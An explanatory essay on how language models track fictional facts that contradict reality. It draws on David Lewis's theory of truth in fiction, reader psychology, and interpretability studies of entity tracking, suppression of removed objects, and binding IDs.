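# How language models keep track of fictional worlds that contradict reality

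## What does it mean for a language model to track a fictional world?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, called the prompt, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, picks one, appends it and repeats. Developers train the program on a very large amount of text, from which it learns many facts about the world, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, that keys are small and that rain makes people wet. A learned fact is anything the model picks up this way, which research papers usually call parametric knowledge.

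People often ask language models to read and write text that isn't meant to be true, such as novels, game scripts and thought experiments. A model tracks a fictional world when its answers match what is true in the story at that point, even where the story contradicts reality. This defines tracking by the model's behaviour and leaves the mechanism open. The model might keep the learned fact intact alongside the story's version, or the story's version might replace or distort the learned fact.

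### Three sentences about a tower and a key

One very short story will serve as the example throughout:

> The Eiffel Tower stands in Rome. Mara sat down beneath it and put her key in the red box. An hour later Teo moved the key to the blue box.

A story fact is anything that is true in this fiction, whether or not it is also true in reality. Different kinds of story facts place different demands on a model.

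The key's location is an invented fact. Mara, Teo and the boxes exist only in these sentences, so nothing in the training data bears on where the key is. A model that answers "red" instead of "blue" has failed at entity tracking, which means following where things are and what state they are in as a text changes them.

The tower's location in the story is a contrary fact, meaning one that contradicts what is true of a real thing. If the model answers "Paris" to a question about the story, the most likely cause is the fact it learned in training, which many sentences in the training data reinforced and only one sentence in the prompt contradicts.

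If a fourth sentence has Mara mention that she used to teach at Hogwarts, a competent model will treat her as a former teacher of magic, although the word "magic" appears nowhere in the prompt. "Hogwarts is a school of magic" is a canon fact, a fact about a published fictional universe that the model learned by training on fiction. A canon fact is untrue of the real world, like a contrary fact, but it comes from training, like a learned fact.

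### What goes on inside the model

A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights, typically billions of them, are set during training and stay the same whatever the prompt. The activations are temporary numbers that the model computes from each prompt using the weights.

Each token position has its own vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, often dozens, and each layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one, and feed-forward blocks, which work on one position at a time, can add information that training associated with what the vector already contains. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

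Suppose a user follows the story with "The key is now in the". The vector at the last "the" initially contains no information about colours. For the model to continue with "blue", attention heads have to copy the colour from the sentence about Teo, and that colour has to influence the prediction more than the one in the sentence about Mara. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", heads can copy "Rome" from the prompt, or the model can produce "Paris" from information stored in its weights.

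In the usual kind of language model, the activations at each position can depend on earlier positions but not on later ones. When Teo moves the key, the activations at "red box" therefore stay the same, and any update has to be stored in activations at later positions. Similarly, "The Eiffel Tower" comes before "Rome", so the activations at that first mention cannot contain the contradiction, though those at later mentions can.

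Researchers have two main ways of finding out what information the activations contain. One is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a particular piece of information from them. To look for the key's location, an experimenter writes many versions of the story with different boxes, records the activations at one layer and one position, and trains the probe to predict the right box. If the probe also predicts the right box for stories it wasn't trained on, the information is present in those activations. The model may not use it, however, since activations contain plenty of information that never affects the output.

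Patching tests whether the model uses a piece of information to produce its answer. The experimenter runs the model on two stories, identical except that Teo chooses the blue box in one and a green box in the other. The experimenter then reruns the blue story, but replaces the activations at one layer and position with those from the green story. If the answer changes to "green", the activations there carry information that causes the answer. Repeating the swap at every layer and position shows where the model carries information about the location between the input and the output. A swap that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the model may carry the same information in several places.

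### Why a story needs most of reality

To track a story well, a model has to use what it learned about the real world, because stories leave nearly everything out. Philosophers of fiction recognized this well before language models existed. Nothing in the example establishes that Mara has a body, that a key can fit in a box, or that a key in the blue box is no longer in the red one. A reader without any outside knowledge could not follow the third sentence.

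Adding every fact about reality to a story fails too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) considers the simplest rule, that whatever follows from the text together with all actual truths is true in the story. The tower is actually in Paris, so this rule produces a contradiction. A workable rule has to specify which facts about reality carry over into the story.

The classic proposal for the filter comes from the philosopher David Lewis. His *Truth in fiction* (1978) treats a claim about a story as carrying the prefix "in the fiction f", whether or not the prefix is spoken. Lewis considers the possible worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact. A claim A is true in the story if some such world where A holds is closer to the actual world, on balance, than every such world where A fails. A story therefore keeps most of reality and changes only what its content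 requires.

On Lewis's account, the tower is still iron in the story, because moving it to Rome does not require changing its material. Rome is still the capital of Italy, so the tower is in Italy. It is unclear whether Italians built it there or somebody shipped it from France, because neither version seems obviously closer to reality, and on his account such questions have no answer in the story. A case of the kind Lewis uses is Sherlock Holmes's liver, which Conan Doyle never mentions. It is true in the stories that Holmes has a liver, but whether it is of average size has no answer.

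The first analysis counts too much as true in a story. If Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at Austerlitz, that becomes true in the Holmes stories. Worse, Holmes solves "The Speckled Band" by concluding that a snake came down a fake bell-rope, but the species Conan Doyle probably had in mind cannot climb ropes. The analysis therefore implies that Holmes got the case wrong, which is plainly a misreading. Lewis offered a second analysis, which measures closeness from the worlds that fit the beliefs openly shared in the community the story came from. This avoids both problems, but it also makes it true that God exists in every Victorian novel that is silent on the question, because Victorian England was openly theistic.

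The second analysis arguably fits a language model better. A model trains on what people wrote, so the facts it learns are much closer to a community's shared beliefs than to the full truth about snakes. It cannot import into a story a fact that nobody recorded, such as the number of Napoleon's hairs.

Other philosophers have doubted that a single rule can determine what is true in a story. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kendall Walton formulated two principles close to Lewis's analyses but then treated both as only rules of thumb. One reason is that some truths in a story come from its genre. In an ordinary zombie story, the zombies stumble rather than run even if the author never mentions their gait, and we can't infer this from facts or anyone's beliefs about the real world. Stacie Friend instead starts by assuming that everything true in reality is also true in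 the story unless the work excludes it. These philosophers disagree about which unstated things are true in a story, but they agree that many must be.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, added that audiences draw on other stories to understand a new one. A dragon in a new tale breathes fire partly because dragons in other tales do, so canon facts fill gaps in new stories just as learned facts do. Lewis also changed his mind about stories that contradict themselves. Dr Watson's war wound is in his shoulder in one passage and in his leg in another, and Lewis came to hold that each location is true in the stories but the conjunction is not, since Watson had only one wound. The key in the example, by contrast, is in the red box first and the blue one later, so a model that treated the two sentences as a contradiction would fail to account for the passage of time.

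*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) applies Lewis's idea to testing language models. It uses the idea to define a continuity error, a contradiction of something the story has established, which it treats as the most general kind of plot hole. A proposition in a story is a continuity error if the other propositions true in the story imply that it is false there. A fuller version of the definition adds readers' background beliefs to those other propositions, provided the beliefs also hold in the fiction. Without this addition, the definition would miss the error if Mara walked from the tower to the Louvre in an hour, because no sentence in the story rules that out. To notice the error, a reader has to know that the Louvre is in Paris and accept the story's location for the tower over the real one.

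To build their test, Sclar and colleagues took existing stories, picked a fact established in the first act and had a model rewrite the later acts as though that fact were false. Human annotators then checked the results. The main set holds 207 of these rewritten stories and 207 unaltered ones, averaging about 730 words. On a second set, with stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, almost all the models they tested did little better than chance at telling flawed stories from sound ones. Those models date from early 2025 and have been replaced several times since, so the scores are out of date. The definition is still useful because it shows that tracking a story and using knowledge of the world are parts of one task.

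### What human readers do with fictional facts

If a story has to draw on real-world knowledge, it might also change that knowledge. Lewis warned in the postscripts that fiction can spread error, for instance when readers already have so much misleading evidence that they will believe a falsehood as soon as it is stated. Psychologists have looked for this effect in experiments, and the alternatives they set out are close to the ones that arise for language models.

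Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, cite a 1985 study by Potts and Peterson as indicating that people store facts from a narrative separately from their knowledge of the world. Gerrig and Prentice (1991), in *The Representation of Fictional Information*, then asked how far readers incorporate such facts into that knowledge and how far they keep them separate. Participants read short stories in which characters discussed real topics and treated some obvious falsehoods as true, such as the claim that most forms of mental illness are contagious. In the first of two experiments, readers took longer than expected to reject these falsehoods afterwards, which suggested that they had incorporated them to some degree. The second experiment found that the same kind of information also remained partly separate. Gerrig and Prentice concluded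 that readers form hybrid representations.

A delay is modest evidence that readers incorporate a claim into their beliefs, since a reader who hesitates before rejecting a claim has still rejected it. The risk of incorporation also depends on the kind of claim. "Mental illness is contagious" does not depend on the story's setting, so a reader could come to believe it about the real world. "The key is in the blue box" applies only within the story. The claim that the tower is in Rome falls somewhere in between. It is about a real thing, but it is so easy to check against memory that few adults would be at risk of believing it.

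Later studies found shifts in belief as well as delays. Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis (1997), in *What readers bring to the processing of fictional texts*, gave students stories containing weak and unsupported assertions, set at their own school or another one. Only the story set at the other school swayed them, which fits the idea that readers are more likely to check what they read when they know the setting. In Green and Brock's experiments, the more absorbed readers were in a story, the more their beliefs agreed with it, and labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference.

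These effects are exceptions, however. Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023) reviewed the field in *Memory of Fictional Information* and concluded that people mostly keep fact and fiction apart in memory, though not always. In one case, readers of a story they knew to be fictional came to believe that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. The researchers also doubt that remembering the source explains the separation, since people know that unicorns are fictional without recalling any particular book about them. They propose that several mechanisms contribute, including an associative link from the memory to the concept of fiction.

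That proposal suggests a looser idea of a compartment, which is useful for describing language models. Two facts can be kept separate even when they are stored together in the same format. One of them might simply carry a marker.

The comparison with human readers is limited because reading changes a person's long-term memory, while a prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged. A model that has only processed the story in its prompt therefore has no equivalent of the new belief the student took away from it. To compare the two, we have to specify which part of the model we mean.

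### Two hypotheses at three levels

Under the "stored apart" hypothesis, the story fact exists alongside an intact learned fact, while under the "written over" hypothesis, it replaces or distorts the learned fact. Each hypothesis can be true at one level of the model and false at another, and much apparent disagreement comes from failing to distinguish the levels. The table lists the observations that would favour each hypothesis, using the tower as the test case.

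| Level | Evidence for "stored apart" | Evidence for "written over" |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | With the story gone from the prompt, the model again places the tower in Paris. | After further training on the story, the model places the tower in Rome with no story in the prompt. |
| Activations | During the story, a probe can recover both Paris and Rome, and patching can change the story answer while leaving the real-world answer alone. | At later mentions of the tower only Rome is recoverable, and patching in those activations makes an ordinary factual question come out as Rome. |
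| Answer | Asked about the story, the model answers Rome; asked about reality in the same conversation, it answers Paris. | The model answers Rome to both questions, or its answers about other real landmarks shift too. |

A prompt cannot change the model's weights, so the top row is already decided for facts supplied in a prompt. The learned fact stays in the weights whatever the story contains, and it can be "written over" only if somebody trains the model further. This level is more interesting for canon facts, because training put them into the same weights as everything else.

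A learned fact can remain in the weights without affecting the current conversation, because it has an effect only if the model retrieves it into the activations. The model can place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, as the prompt does, in at least three ways. It may never retrieve Paris. It may retrieve Paris but follow the prompt anyway, with both cities present in the activations and Rome the stronger. Or it may retrieve Paris and then cancel it in a later layer. The output looks the same in all three cases. The second is the clearest form of "stored apart" in the activations, and the third is closest to "written over". The first is neither, since it leaves the learned fact intact but unused.

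Probes can be misleading because "Eiffel Tower" appears with "Paris" so often in ordinary text that a probe might detect only this association, making it seem that the model is still using the learned fact when it isn't. A sensible precaution is to train the probe on other landmarks and then test it on the tower. Even if the probe doesn't find Paris, the information may be there in a form too complicated for a small classifier to detect. Patching gives firmer evidence because it changes the model's activations and shows how the answer changes. An experimenter can take the activations at a late mention of the tower in the story and insert them into a run where the model is asked only where the Eiffel Tower is. If the model answered "Rome", that would mean the story fact had become part of how it represents the tower. If it answered "Paris", that would suggest the story fact is stored somewhere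 else, perhaps still at the word "Rome" in the first sentence, where an attention head could retrieve it when needed.

Even if a fictional location clearly overwrote the real one in the activations, it would do so only at some token positions and layers. The model could retrieve the real location from its weights at the next mention of the tower. So a model could stop representing the tower as being in Paris for a paragraph and still answer correctly when the user asks about the real tower.

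A model's answers are the easiest thing to observe, but they are also the easiest to misread, partly for Lewis's reason. Within the story, moving the tower to Italy should have further consequences, such as a visitor expecting to hear Italian at the ticket office. A model that draws those conclusions is tracking the story well. They count as damage only when they appear in answers about the real world, so an experimenter who wants to detect overwriting has to make clear which world the question is about.

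## How does a model keep track of what changes in a story?

Mara's key is easier to study than the tower, because no learned fact competes with the story over where the key is.

A reader could follow the key by keeping a running state, a record of where everything is, and updating it after every sentence. Or the reader could remember only the sentences and, when asked a question, look back for the relevant ones and work out the answer. Both methods can give right answers, but they fail in different cases, and only a running state would give a model anything like a picture of the fictional world between questions.

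### Early evidence for a running state

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for a record of the current state of the described world in BART and T5, two models in which an encoder processes the whole passage before a decoder generates any text. One set of passages, Alchemy, lists the contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The other comes from TextWorld, which generates simple adventure games in which a player opens chests and picks up keys. They trained the models further on these texts, froze the weights, and trained a linear probe to predict the current state of each thing from the activations at the words that mention it.

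In Alchemy the probe got a beaker's final contents exactly right about 75% of the time, and in TextWorld it was right about more than 95% of the entities. It recovered the complete state of the world far less often, in 14.3% of cases for Alchemy and 53.8% for TextWorld with T5, the better of the two models.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information. They wrote one passage that ended by draining the first beaker and another that ended by draining the second. They then replaced the first passage's activations at the second beaker's opening description with those from the second passage. Neither passage described both beakers as empty, yet 75.4% of the instructions T5 then generated made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% without the swap. The swap could work because an encoder, unlike most language models, reads in both directions, so the activations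 at a beaker's opening description can reflect a later draining.

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, analyzed the 75% result. An Alchemy instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the beaker states that the probe had to predict were the same as at the start. Many of the others were empty, which can be predicted from an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" without knowing what the beaker held before. These easy cases made up 87.6% of the data. The probe scored 86.8% on them and 3.1% on the rest, where the answer depends on combining the starting contents with later events. The swap experiment also relied on drained beakers, so it is good evidence that the models mark a beaker as emptied and use the mark, but it doesn't show that they can track a quantity through several pours.

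Kim and Schuster then built a test without the easy cases. A passage describes seven boxes holding up to three objects each, chosen from 100 common nouns such as "book", "rock" and "brain". Twelve random operations follow, each putting an object into a box, taking one out or moving one to another box. No operation empties a box outright, so the model can't get the answer from a single sentence. The model has to complete "Box 1 contains", and an answer is correct only if it names exactly the right objects. Because accuracy depends on how many operations affected the box, Kim and Schuster reported it separately for each number of operations.

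Flan-T5 mostly repeated the box's starting contents. Among the models in the main comparison, only one from the GPT-3.5 series consistently beat a baseline that guessed among the objects mentioned alongside the box, and it was still right more than 25% of the time after seven changes to the box. GPT-3 was the same size but did not consistently beat the baseline. The GPT-3.5 models had trained on a large amount of computer code as well as text, and Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) later found, in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, that extra training on code also helps open models on this task. Kim and Schuster also trained a smaller, mostly text-based T5 directly on the box task, and it learned to do some real tracking, even with objects absent from that training or with longer sequences of operations.

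### What the activations contain when the question arrives

Scores on the box task don't show how a model arrives at its answers. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of three models that read from left to right: CodeLlama-13B (used for most of the experiments), Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-2B. They reworded the box task slightly and named its operations PUT, REMOVE and MOVE.

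If a model keeps a running state, its activations at the end of the passage should encode where every object is, whichever box the question concerns. Tang and colleagues examined the activations at the last token before the answer, the final "the" in "Box 1 contains the". For each of the 100 possible objects, they trained a global probe to predict which of the seven boxes held it, or that none did. They also trained local probes to predict only whether an object was in the box named in the question. Few of the 100 objects appear in any one passage, so a probe could score well by always predicting "not present". To prevent this, they scored the probes only on objects that the passage mentioned.

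On those objects, the global probes for CodeLlama stayed below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12), while the local probes came close to 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). Probes that only predicted whether the passage had mentioned an object also scored highly. So when the model answers, its activations contain a list of the objects in the story and fairly accurate information about which ones are in the queried box, but very little about where the others are. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

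The figure of 0.9 somewhat overstates how well the local probes performed. They identified 63% of the objects in the queried box, and only 57% of the objects they predicted to be there were in it.

The model might also store a running state at tokens other than the last one. After "Put the watch into Box 1", for example, the activations at "1" could encode everything now in that box, and the model could read off the latest version. Tang and colleagues also trained probes at those positions. For CodeLlama, the probes found only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they identified were actually there.

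The probes also showed no sign that the models wait for the question and then apply the operations one after another, layer by layer. If they did, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. Both were readable around the same layers, though the earlier contents were read less accurately. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models keep no running state and instead gather facts from the whole passage in parallel, once the question shows which ones are relevant.

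A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, but this failure is consistent across positions and layers, and the same kind of probe succeeds for the queried box. Small models trained on abstract puzzles do combine updates layer by layer, so the architecture allows it. Tang and colleagues suspect that ordinary language models don't do this because the passage names every object outright, so they can copy the answer from the text.

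### How a model takes something out of a box

A language model tracks an object put into a box in much the same way as one that was there from the beginning. When the model reads "Put the watch into Box 1", attention heads at the box number collect information about the phrase, which links the watch to the box. When the question mentions Box 1, other heads look back to earlier mentions of the box and pass on order identifiers, which are labels for the linked objects' positions in the text. A last group of heads copies the objects' names into the prediction. Tang and colleagues traced these steps by patching individual heads. The model uses partly different heads for the initial description and the PUT operation, but they pass on the position in the same format.

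REMOVE is stranger because a model can't copy an absence, so it has to lower the probability of a word it would otherwise produce. Tang and colleagues compared how highly the removed object ranked among the possible next words in passages with and without a REMOVE sentence. With that sentence, the object dropped relative to the other objects, as it should. It also dropped, though by less, when the question was about a box other than the one it was removed from, which suggested that the signal is not tied to a particular box.

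Tang and colleagues then used probes to look for the signal that marks an object as removed, and found it both at the object's name in the REMOVE sentence and at the box number. To test which one matters, they erased the signal at one position and reran the model. Erasing it at the object's name brought the removed object back into the answer, while erasing it at the box number changed nothing for that object. The model therefore tags the object as gone without tying the tag to a particular box, and the tag suppresses the object everywhere. The signal at the box number, which the model doesn't use, is more precise, but it fades as the passage gets longer, while the tag on the object holds steady.

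MOVE combines the two operations. It puts a suppression tag on the object and links the object to its new box.

If a story behaves like the box task, the example of the key and the boxes works as follows. When the model reads that Mara put her key in the red box, the activations at "red box" link the key to it. When it reads that Teo moved the key to the blue box, the activations at "key" in that sentence gain a suppression tag, and those at "blue box" link the key to the blue box. The activations don't directly record that the red box is now empty. If a user then asks what the red box contains, the model retrieves the key from Mara's sentence, but the tag from Teo's sentence makes "key" a less likely answer. If the user asks about the blue box, the link in Teo's sentence has to outweigh the same tag for the model to answer "key".

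This shortcut gives the right answers as long as the story has only one key. It also works in the original box task, where no two boxes hold the same kind of object, so removing the book from the world gives the same answers as removing it from Box 3. Tang and colleagues saw that three changes would break the shortcut, and wrote 300 passages for each. The table restates their cases using the story of the key. "Failure" means the model wrongly dropped the object, and "repair" is the share of those failures fixed by erasing the tag at the layer where that worked best.

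| What happens in the story | Correct answer | Failure, CodeLlama-13B | Failure, Llama-3.1-70B | Repair, 13B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara's key is in the red box. Someone removes "the key" from a green box that never held it. | The red box still holds the key. | 84% | 49% | 66% / 59% |
| The red and green boxes each hold a key. Someone removes the one in the green box. | The red box still holds a key. | 56% | 27% | 73% / 74% |
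| Someone removes the key from the red box and then puts it in the green one. | The green box holds the key. | 62% | 1% | 24% / 50% |

The first two repairs are strong evidence for the account, which was worked out on ordinary passages but predicted the errors and identified where to correct many of them. The repair works less well when the key comes back, because the model also has to get the order of events right, and erasing a tag doesn't provide that information. Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever makes this mistake (its repair rate is based on a handful of cases), so the larger model must have some way of letting a later event override an earlier one.

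These situations are common in fiction. For example, a burglar may search an empty drawer, two sisters may own identical rings, or a hero may lose a sword in one chapter and recover it in another.

It is less certain how widely this account applies. CodeLlama is poor at the full task. With no worked examples in its prompt, it named the exact contents of non-empty boxes only 12.6% of the time after a single change to the box. Tang and colleagues therefore traced the PUT and REMOVE mechanisms mostly on cases where at least the first object it named was right. Given two worked examples, Llama-3.1-70B reached 91.3% after one change and 57.3% after seven. Worked examples may alter the mechanism itself, since they changed some of the suppression patterns. All three models are also much less capable than current ones. But the suppression of removed objects also appeared in several other model families,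 including models that Tang and colleagues list as having no code in their training, so it isn't specific to CodeLlama.

### Tracking in something closer to a story

Few people could do the box task without pencil and paper, and it reads more like a program than a story. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) instead uses generated short stories about people tidying a room. In one, Lila puts a bookmark into a bag, moves it to a drawer and glances out of the window, and the question is where the bookmark is. The stories have five levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects across four places.

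Drożdż and Heilbron gave the first four levels to 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. Accuracy fell from 87.2% at the simplest level to 65.0% at the fourth when people had to name the place themselves, and from 89.0% to 76.0% when they chose between options. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference, so the difficulty seems to come from the number of things to follow rather than the length of the text. If anything, these averages overstate people's accuracy, because the analysis of each task excluded anyone who scored below 50% on it.

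The version with options tested models by comparing the probabilities they gave to two continuations, one consistent with the story and one not. In the Pythia family, accuracy rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters (weights) to 89.6% at 12 billion. Drożdż and Heilbron place human-level performance at 410 million parameters, far below the 175 billion of GPT-3, which had failed the box task. The OLMo 2 family also improved with size, except that its 32-billion-parameter base model did worse than the 13-billion one. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed near the maximum at every level. When versions of OLMo 2 trained to follow instructions had to name the place in their own words, accuracy rose from 55.3% at 1 billion parameters to 93.5% at 32 billion.

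Much of the gap between 410 million and 175 billion parameters probably comes from differences between the tests. In these stories a model has to say where an object is, while in the box task it has to say what a box contains. A model can locate the bookmark by finding the last sentence that moves it and copying the destination, but to say what is in the drawer it has to collect everything that anyone put there and leave out whatever has since been removed. Some of the wrong continuations are also easy to reject. In one published example, Dora puts a photo into a bag, and the wrong continuation has her take it out of a drawer, which the story has not mentioned. A model could get this right just by favouring words that have already appeared. Other examples use the object's former location as the wrong answer, which is a fairer test. Drożdż and Heilbron say that what a model needs for tracking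 depends on how tracking is measured, and that their results can't identify the method a model uses.

Drożdż and Heilbron's check on word associations bears more directly on fiction. A model might predict that a key is in a box because keys and boxes often appear together. To test this, they also ran the stories with invented words such as "rint" and "kel", and with improbable objects. These included things that would be odd in a bedroom, such as a squid or a kidney, things too large for a drawer, such as a volcano or a cathedral, and a few that were not physical, such as justice. The models assigned these stories probabilities at least 100 million times lower than the ordinary version, but their accuracy stayed within three percentage points of their accuracy on that version.

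A model can evidently follow an invented fact even when the fact is implausible. The result is much weaker evidence that it can follow a fact that contradicts what it has learned. A cathedral in a drawer is absurd, but the model has not learned a competing answer about which container the cathedral is in. The possible answers are always the same few containers, and the cathedral is about equally absurd in all of them, so the absurdity doesn't favour a wrong answer. The Eiffel Tower in Rome is physically far less strange, but it is a harder test because the model has learned that the tower is in Paris.

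### When the wording changes slightly

If a model follows a story, a small change of wording should alter its answer only when the change matters. Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRAGWORLD*, using conversations rather than narratives. They made seven kinds of small changes to existing dialogues with yes-or-no questions. In one, a speaker says that Noah left oranges in the garage instead of saying that he didn't. In others, "apples and oranges" becomes "apples or oranges", or two objects trade places. Another adds a detail that goes against common sense, such as a birthday cake that changes colour whenever someone claps.

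Vashistha and colleagues measured robust accuracy, the share of conversations for which a model answered both the original and every altered version correctly. On the set they wrote by hand, Llama-3.1-8B answered 74.5% of the originals and 72.1% of the altered versions correctly, but its robust accuracy was 49.0%. GPT-3.5's figures were 71.4%, 70.9% and 42.9%.

The altered conversations were hardly more difficult on average, so the fall in scores is less dramatic than it looks. Any model that is right about seven times in ten will have trouble getting a whole group of questions right. Many of the models also favoured one answer. GPT-3.5 was right 93.7% of the time when the answer was "no" and 52.7% when it was "yes", so it was bound to do worse when a change turned a "no" into a "yes". The benchmark does show that a correct answer to one version is weak evidence that the model has followed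 the conversation, since the same model often fails on a near copy. In a separate test of entity tracking on 364 questions, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-8B reached about 85%, while Llama-3.2-1B answered "no" to nearly everything and scored 52%. All of these models are small or old, so their scores don't show the limit of what current models can do.

### What is left of "the state of the fictional world"

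If Tang and colleagues are right, no part of the model contains the whole situation in the story after Teo moves the key. "The state of the fictional world" can still mean the set of answers the model would give if asked at that point. On this view, the text and the activations determine the state, but the model works out only a small part of it when asked a question.

If a model searches the story again for each question instead of keeping a running record, its answers can contradict each other. It might answer "Where is the key?" with "in the blue box" but "What is in the red box?" with "the key", because it draws on different sentences for each question. This contradiction would be unexpected if the model kept a running record, because an error in the record would affect both answers in the same way. Experimenters could therefore help distinguish the two explanations by asking both kinds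 of question about the same event and checking whether the mistakes agree. Contradictions may be more common in long texts, where the model has more to search and some of the signals fade.

A model that retrieves on demand should also have more trouble with consequences that no sentence states. If the key is in the blue box and Teo carries the box to Milan, the key is now in Milan, but no sentence mentions the two together. A model with a running state would update the key's location when the box moves. A model that retrieves on demand has to find that the key is in the box and then find where the box went, all after the question arrives. Neither the box task nor the tidying stories test this, because neither includes a container that moves.

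We shouldn't expect a language model to keep a complete record of a story's world, since no reader has in mind everything that Lewis would count as true in a story. The question is how much a reader works out in advance. Drożdż and Heilbron attribute the drop in human scores on more complex stories to the effort of maintaining a model of the situation while reading. That may be right, but the smaller language models they tested also did worse on more complex stories, so a drop in scores alone doesn't show that a reader keeps track of the situation as it changes.

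A model can also write the state down. If it lists the contents of each box before answering, it can refer to the list in later steps instead of the whole story. Tang and colleagues suggest that reasoning in writing helps with tracking because it divides the task into shorter stretches, over which the signals fade less. The model then keeps a running state, but as text, and a mistake in the list will affect every step that relies on it.

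A model may well handle the tower's location the same way, although Tang and colleagues studied only invented facts. If it retrieves facts only when it needs them, it would not keep a map of the story's Europe on which to move the tower from Paris to Rome. The two cities would conflict only when a question, or another mention of the tower, made the model retrieve the tower's location.

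## How does a model attach attributes to the right character or object?

A model that looks facts up only when a question arrives must still track which facts go together. Suppose a story begins, "Mara carries the red box. Teo carries the blue box." A list of only the names and colors (Mara, Teo, red, blue) would be the same if the two had swapped boxes. Researchers call linking attributes to their owners "binding", and psychologists have long studied how people do it.

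The way a model binds attributes could also affect whether it keeps what it learned about the tower. If it links the tower to Rome by giving them matching labels, its representation of the tower could stay unchanged, but if it writes "Rome" into that representation, the story fact might displace the learned one.

### Matching tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied binding with prompts such as one saying that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. The model then has to name Bob's city. "Bangkok" doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model must link Bob to Thailand and recall the capital from its weights. Most experiments used LLaMA-30b, a model from early 2023 with about 30 billion parameters.

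They proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract label, a binding ID, and adds it to the activations of both members of the pair:

> activation at an entity = fₑ(e) + bₑ(k)
>
> activation at an attribute = fₐ(a) + bₐ(k)

Here e is an entity such as Mara, a is an attribute such as red, and k is the number of the pair, counting from zero. The f terms are content vectors, which represent what the word means. The b terms are binding vectors, which represent only which pair the word belongs to. To answer a question about Teo, the model looks up the attribute whose binding vector matches his. The two binding vectors don't have to be identical, as long as the model can match them.

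Feng and Steinhardt tested the formula by changing the binding vectors while keeping the content fixed. They couldn't measure a binding vector by itself, because every activation also contains content, but they could estimate the difference between two. They subtracted activations at the first country in a prompt from activations at the second and averaged the result over 500 samples. The same countries appear in both positions, so their content cancels out and leaves bₐ(1) − bₐ(0).

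In the box story, adding this difference to "red" and subtracting it from "blue" would swap the boxes' tags. The table shows the formula's predictions. Its last row shows the share of answers that still matched the original text after the same changes in the experiment with capitals.

| | No change | Exchange the boxes' tags | Exchange the characters' tags | Exchange both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | fₑ(Mara) + bₑ(0) | fₑ(Mara) + bₑ(0) | fₑ(Mara) + bₑ(1) | fₑ(Mara) + bₑ(1) |
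| Teo | fₑ(Teo) + bₑ(1) | fₑ(Teo) + bₑ(1) | fₑ(Teo) + bₑ(0) | fₑ(Teo) + bₑ(0) |
| Red | fₐ(red) + bₐ(0) | fₐ(red) + bₐ(1) | fₐ(red) + bₐ(0) | fₐ(red) + bₐ(1) |
| Blue | fₐ(blue) + bₐ(1) | fₐ(blue) + bₐ(0) | fₐ(blue) + bₐ(1) | fₐ(blue) + bₐ(0) |
| Mara's box | red | blue | blue | red |
| Answers matching the text (capitals) | 99–100% | 0–3% | 0–1% | 97–99% |

Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the direction of the change matters. The scores correct for the model's tendency to favour whichever attribute comes later in the text.

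Feng and Steinhardt also tested whether the tag is simply the word's position in the text. The LLaMA models apply position information separately at every layer, so an experimenter can change an activation's apparent position. Swapping the apparent positions of the two names hardly changed the answers. Swapping those of the countries had a small effect, which they attribute to the same bias towards later attributes. The tag is therefore part of the activation and moves with it.

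Feng and Steinhardt also tested which vectors can serve as tags. They erased the difference between the two pairs' tags, which left the model at chance accuracy, and then added new tags made by mixing the differences found in prompts with three pairs. The model was right about half the time when the two new tags were close together, but reliably right when they were far apart, even for mixtures unlike any tag it had produced itself. Valid tags seem to fill a continuous region of the activations, which they call a binding subspace, and a tag works as long as it is far enough from the others. This suggests that a model could confuse characters whose tags are too similar, although they didn't test large casts of characters.

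Tags estimated from one kind of sentence also work on others. On prompts with three people and three countries, where guessing gives 33%, the model scored 88% with tags estimated from those same prompts, 80% with tags from prompts about who likes which fruit, and 71% with tags from prompts about coloured shapes. It scored 87% with tags from prompts that listed all the names before all the countries, so binding doesn't depend on the name and the country sharing a clause. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tried from the LLaMA and Pythia families.

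The method also works when two characters have the same name. In one set of prompts, Carol from Italy likes arts and Carol from Japan likes hunting. The model answered correctly, and exchanging tags reversed its answers, as before, so the name alone doesn't determine which attribute the model retrieves.

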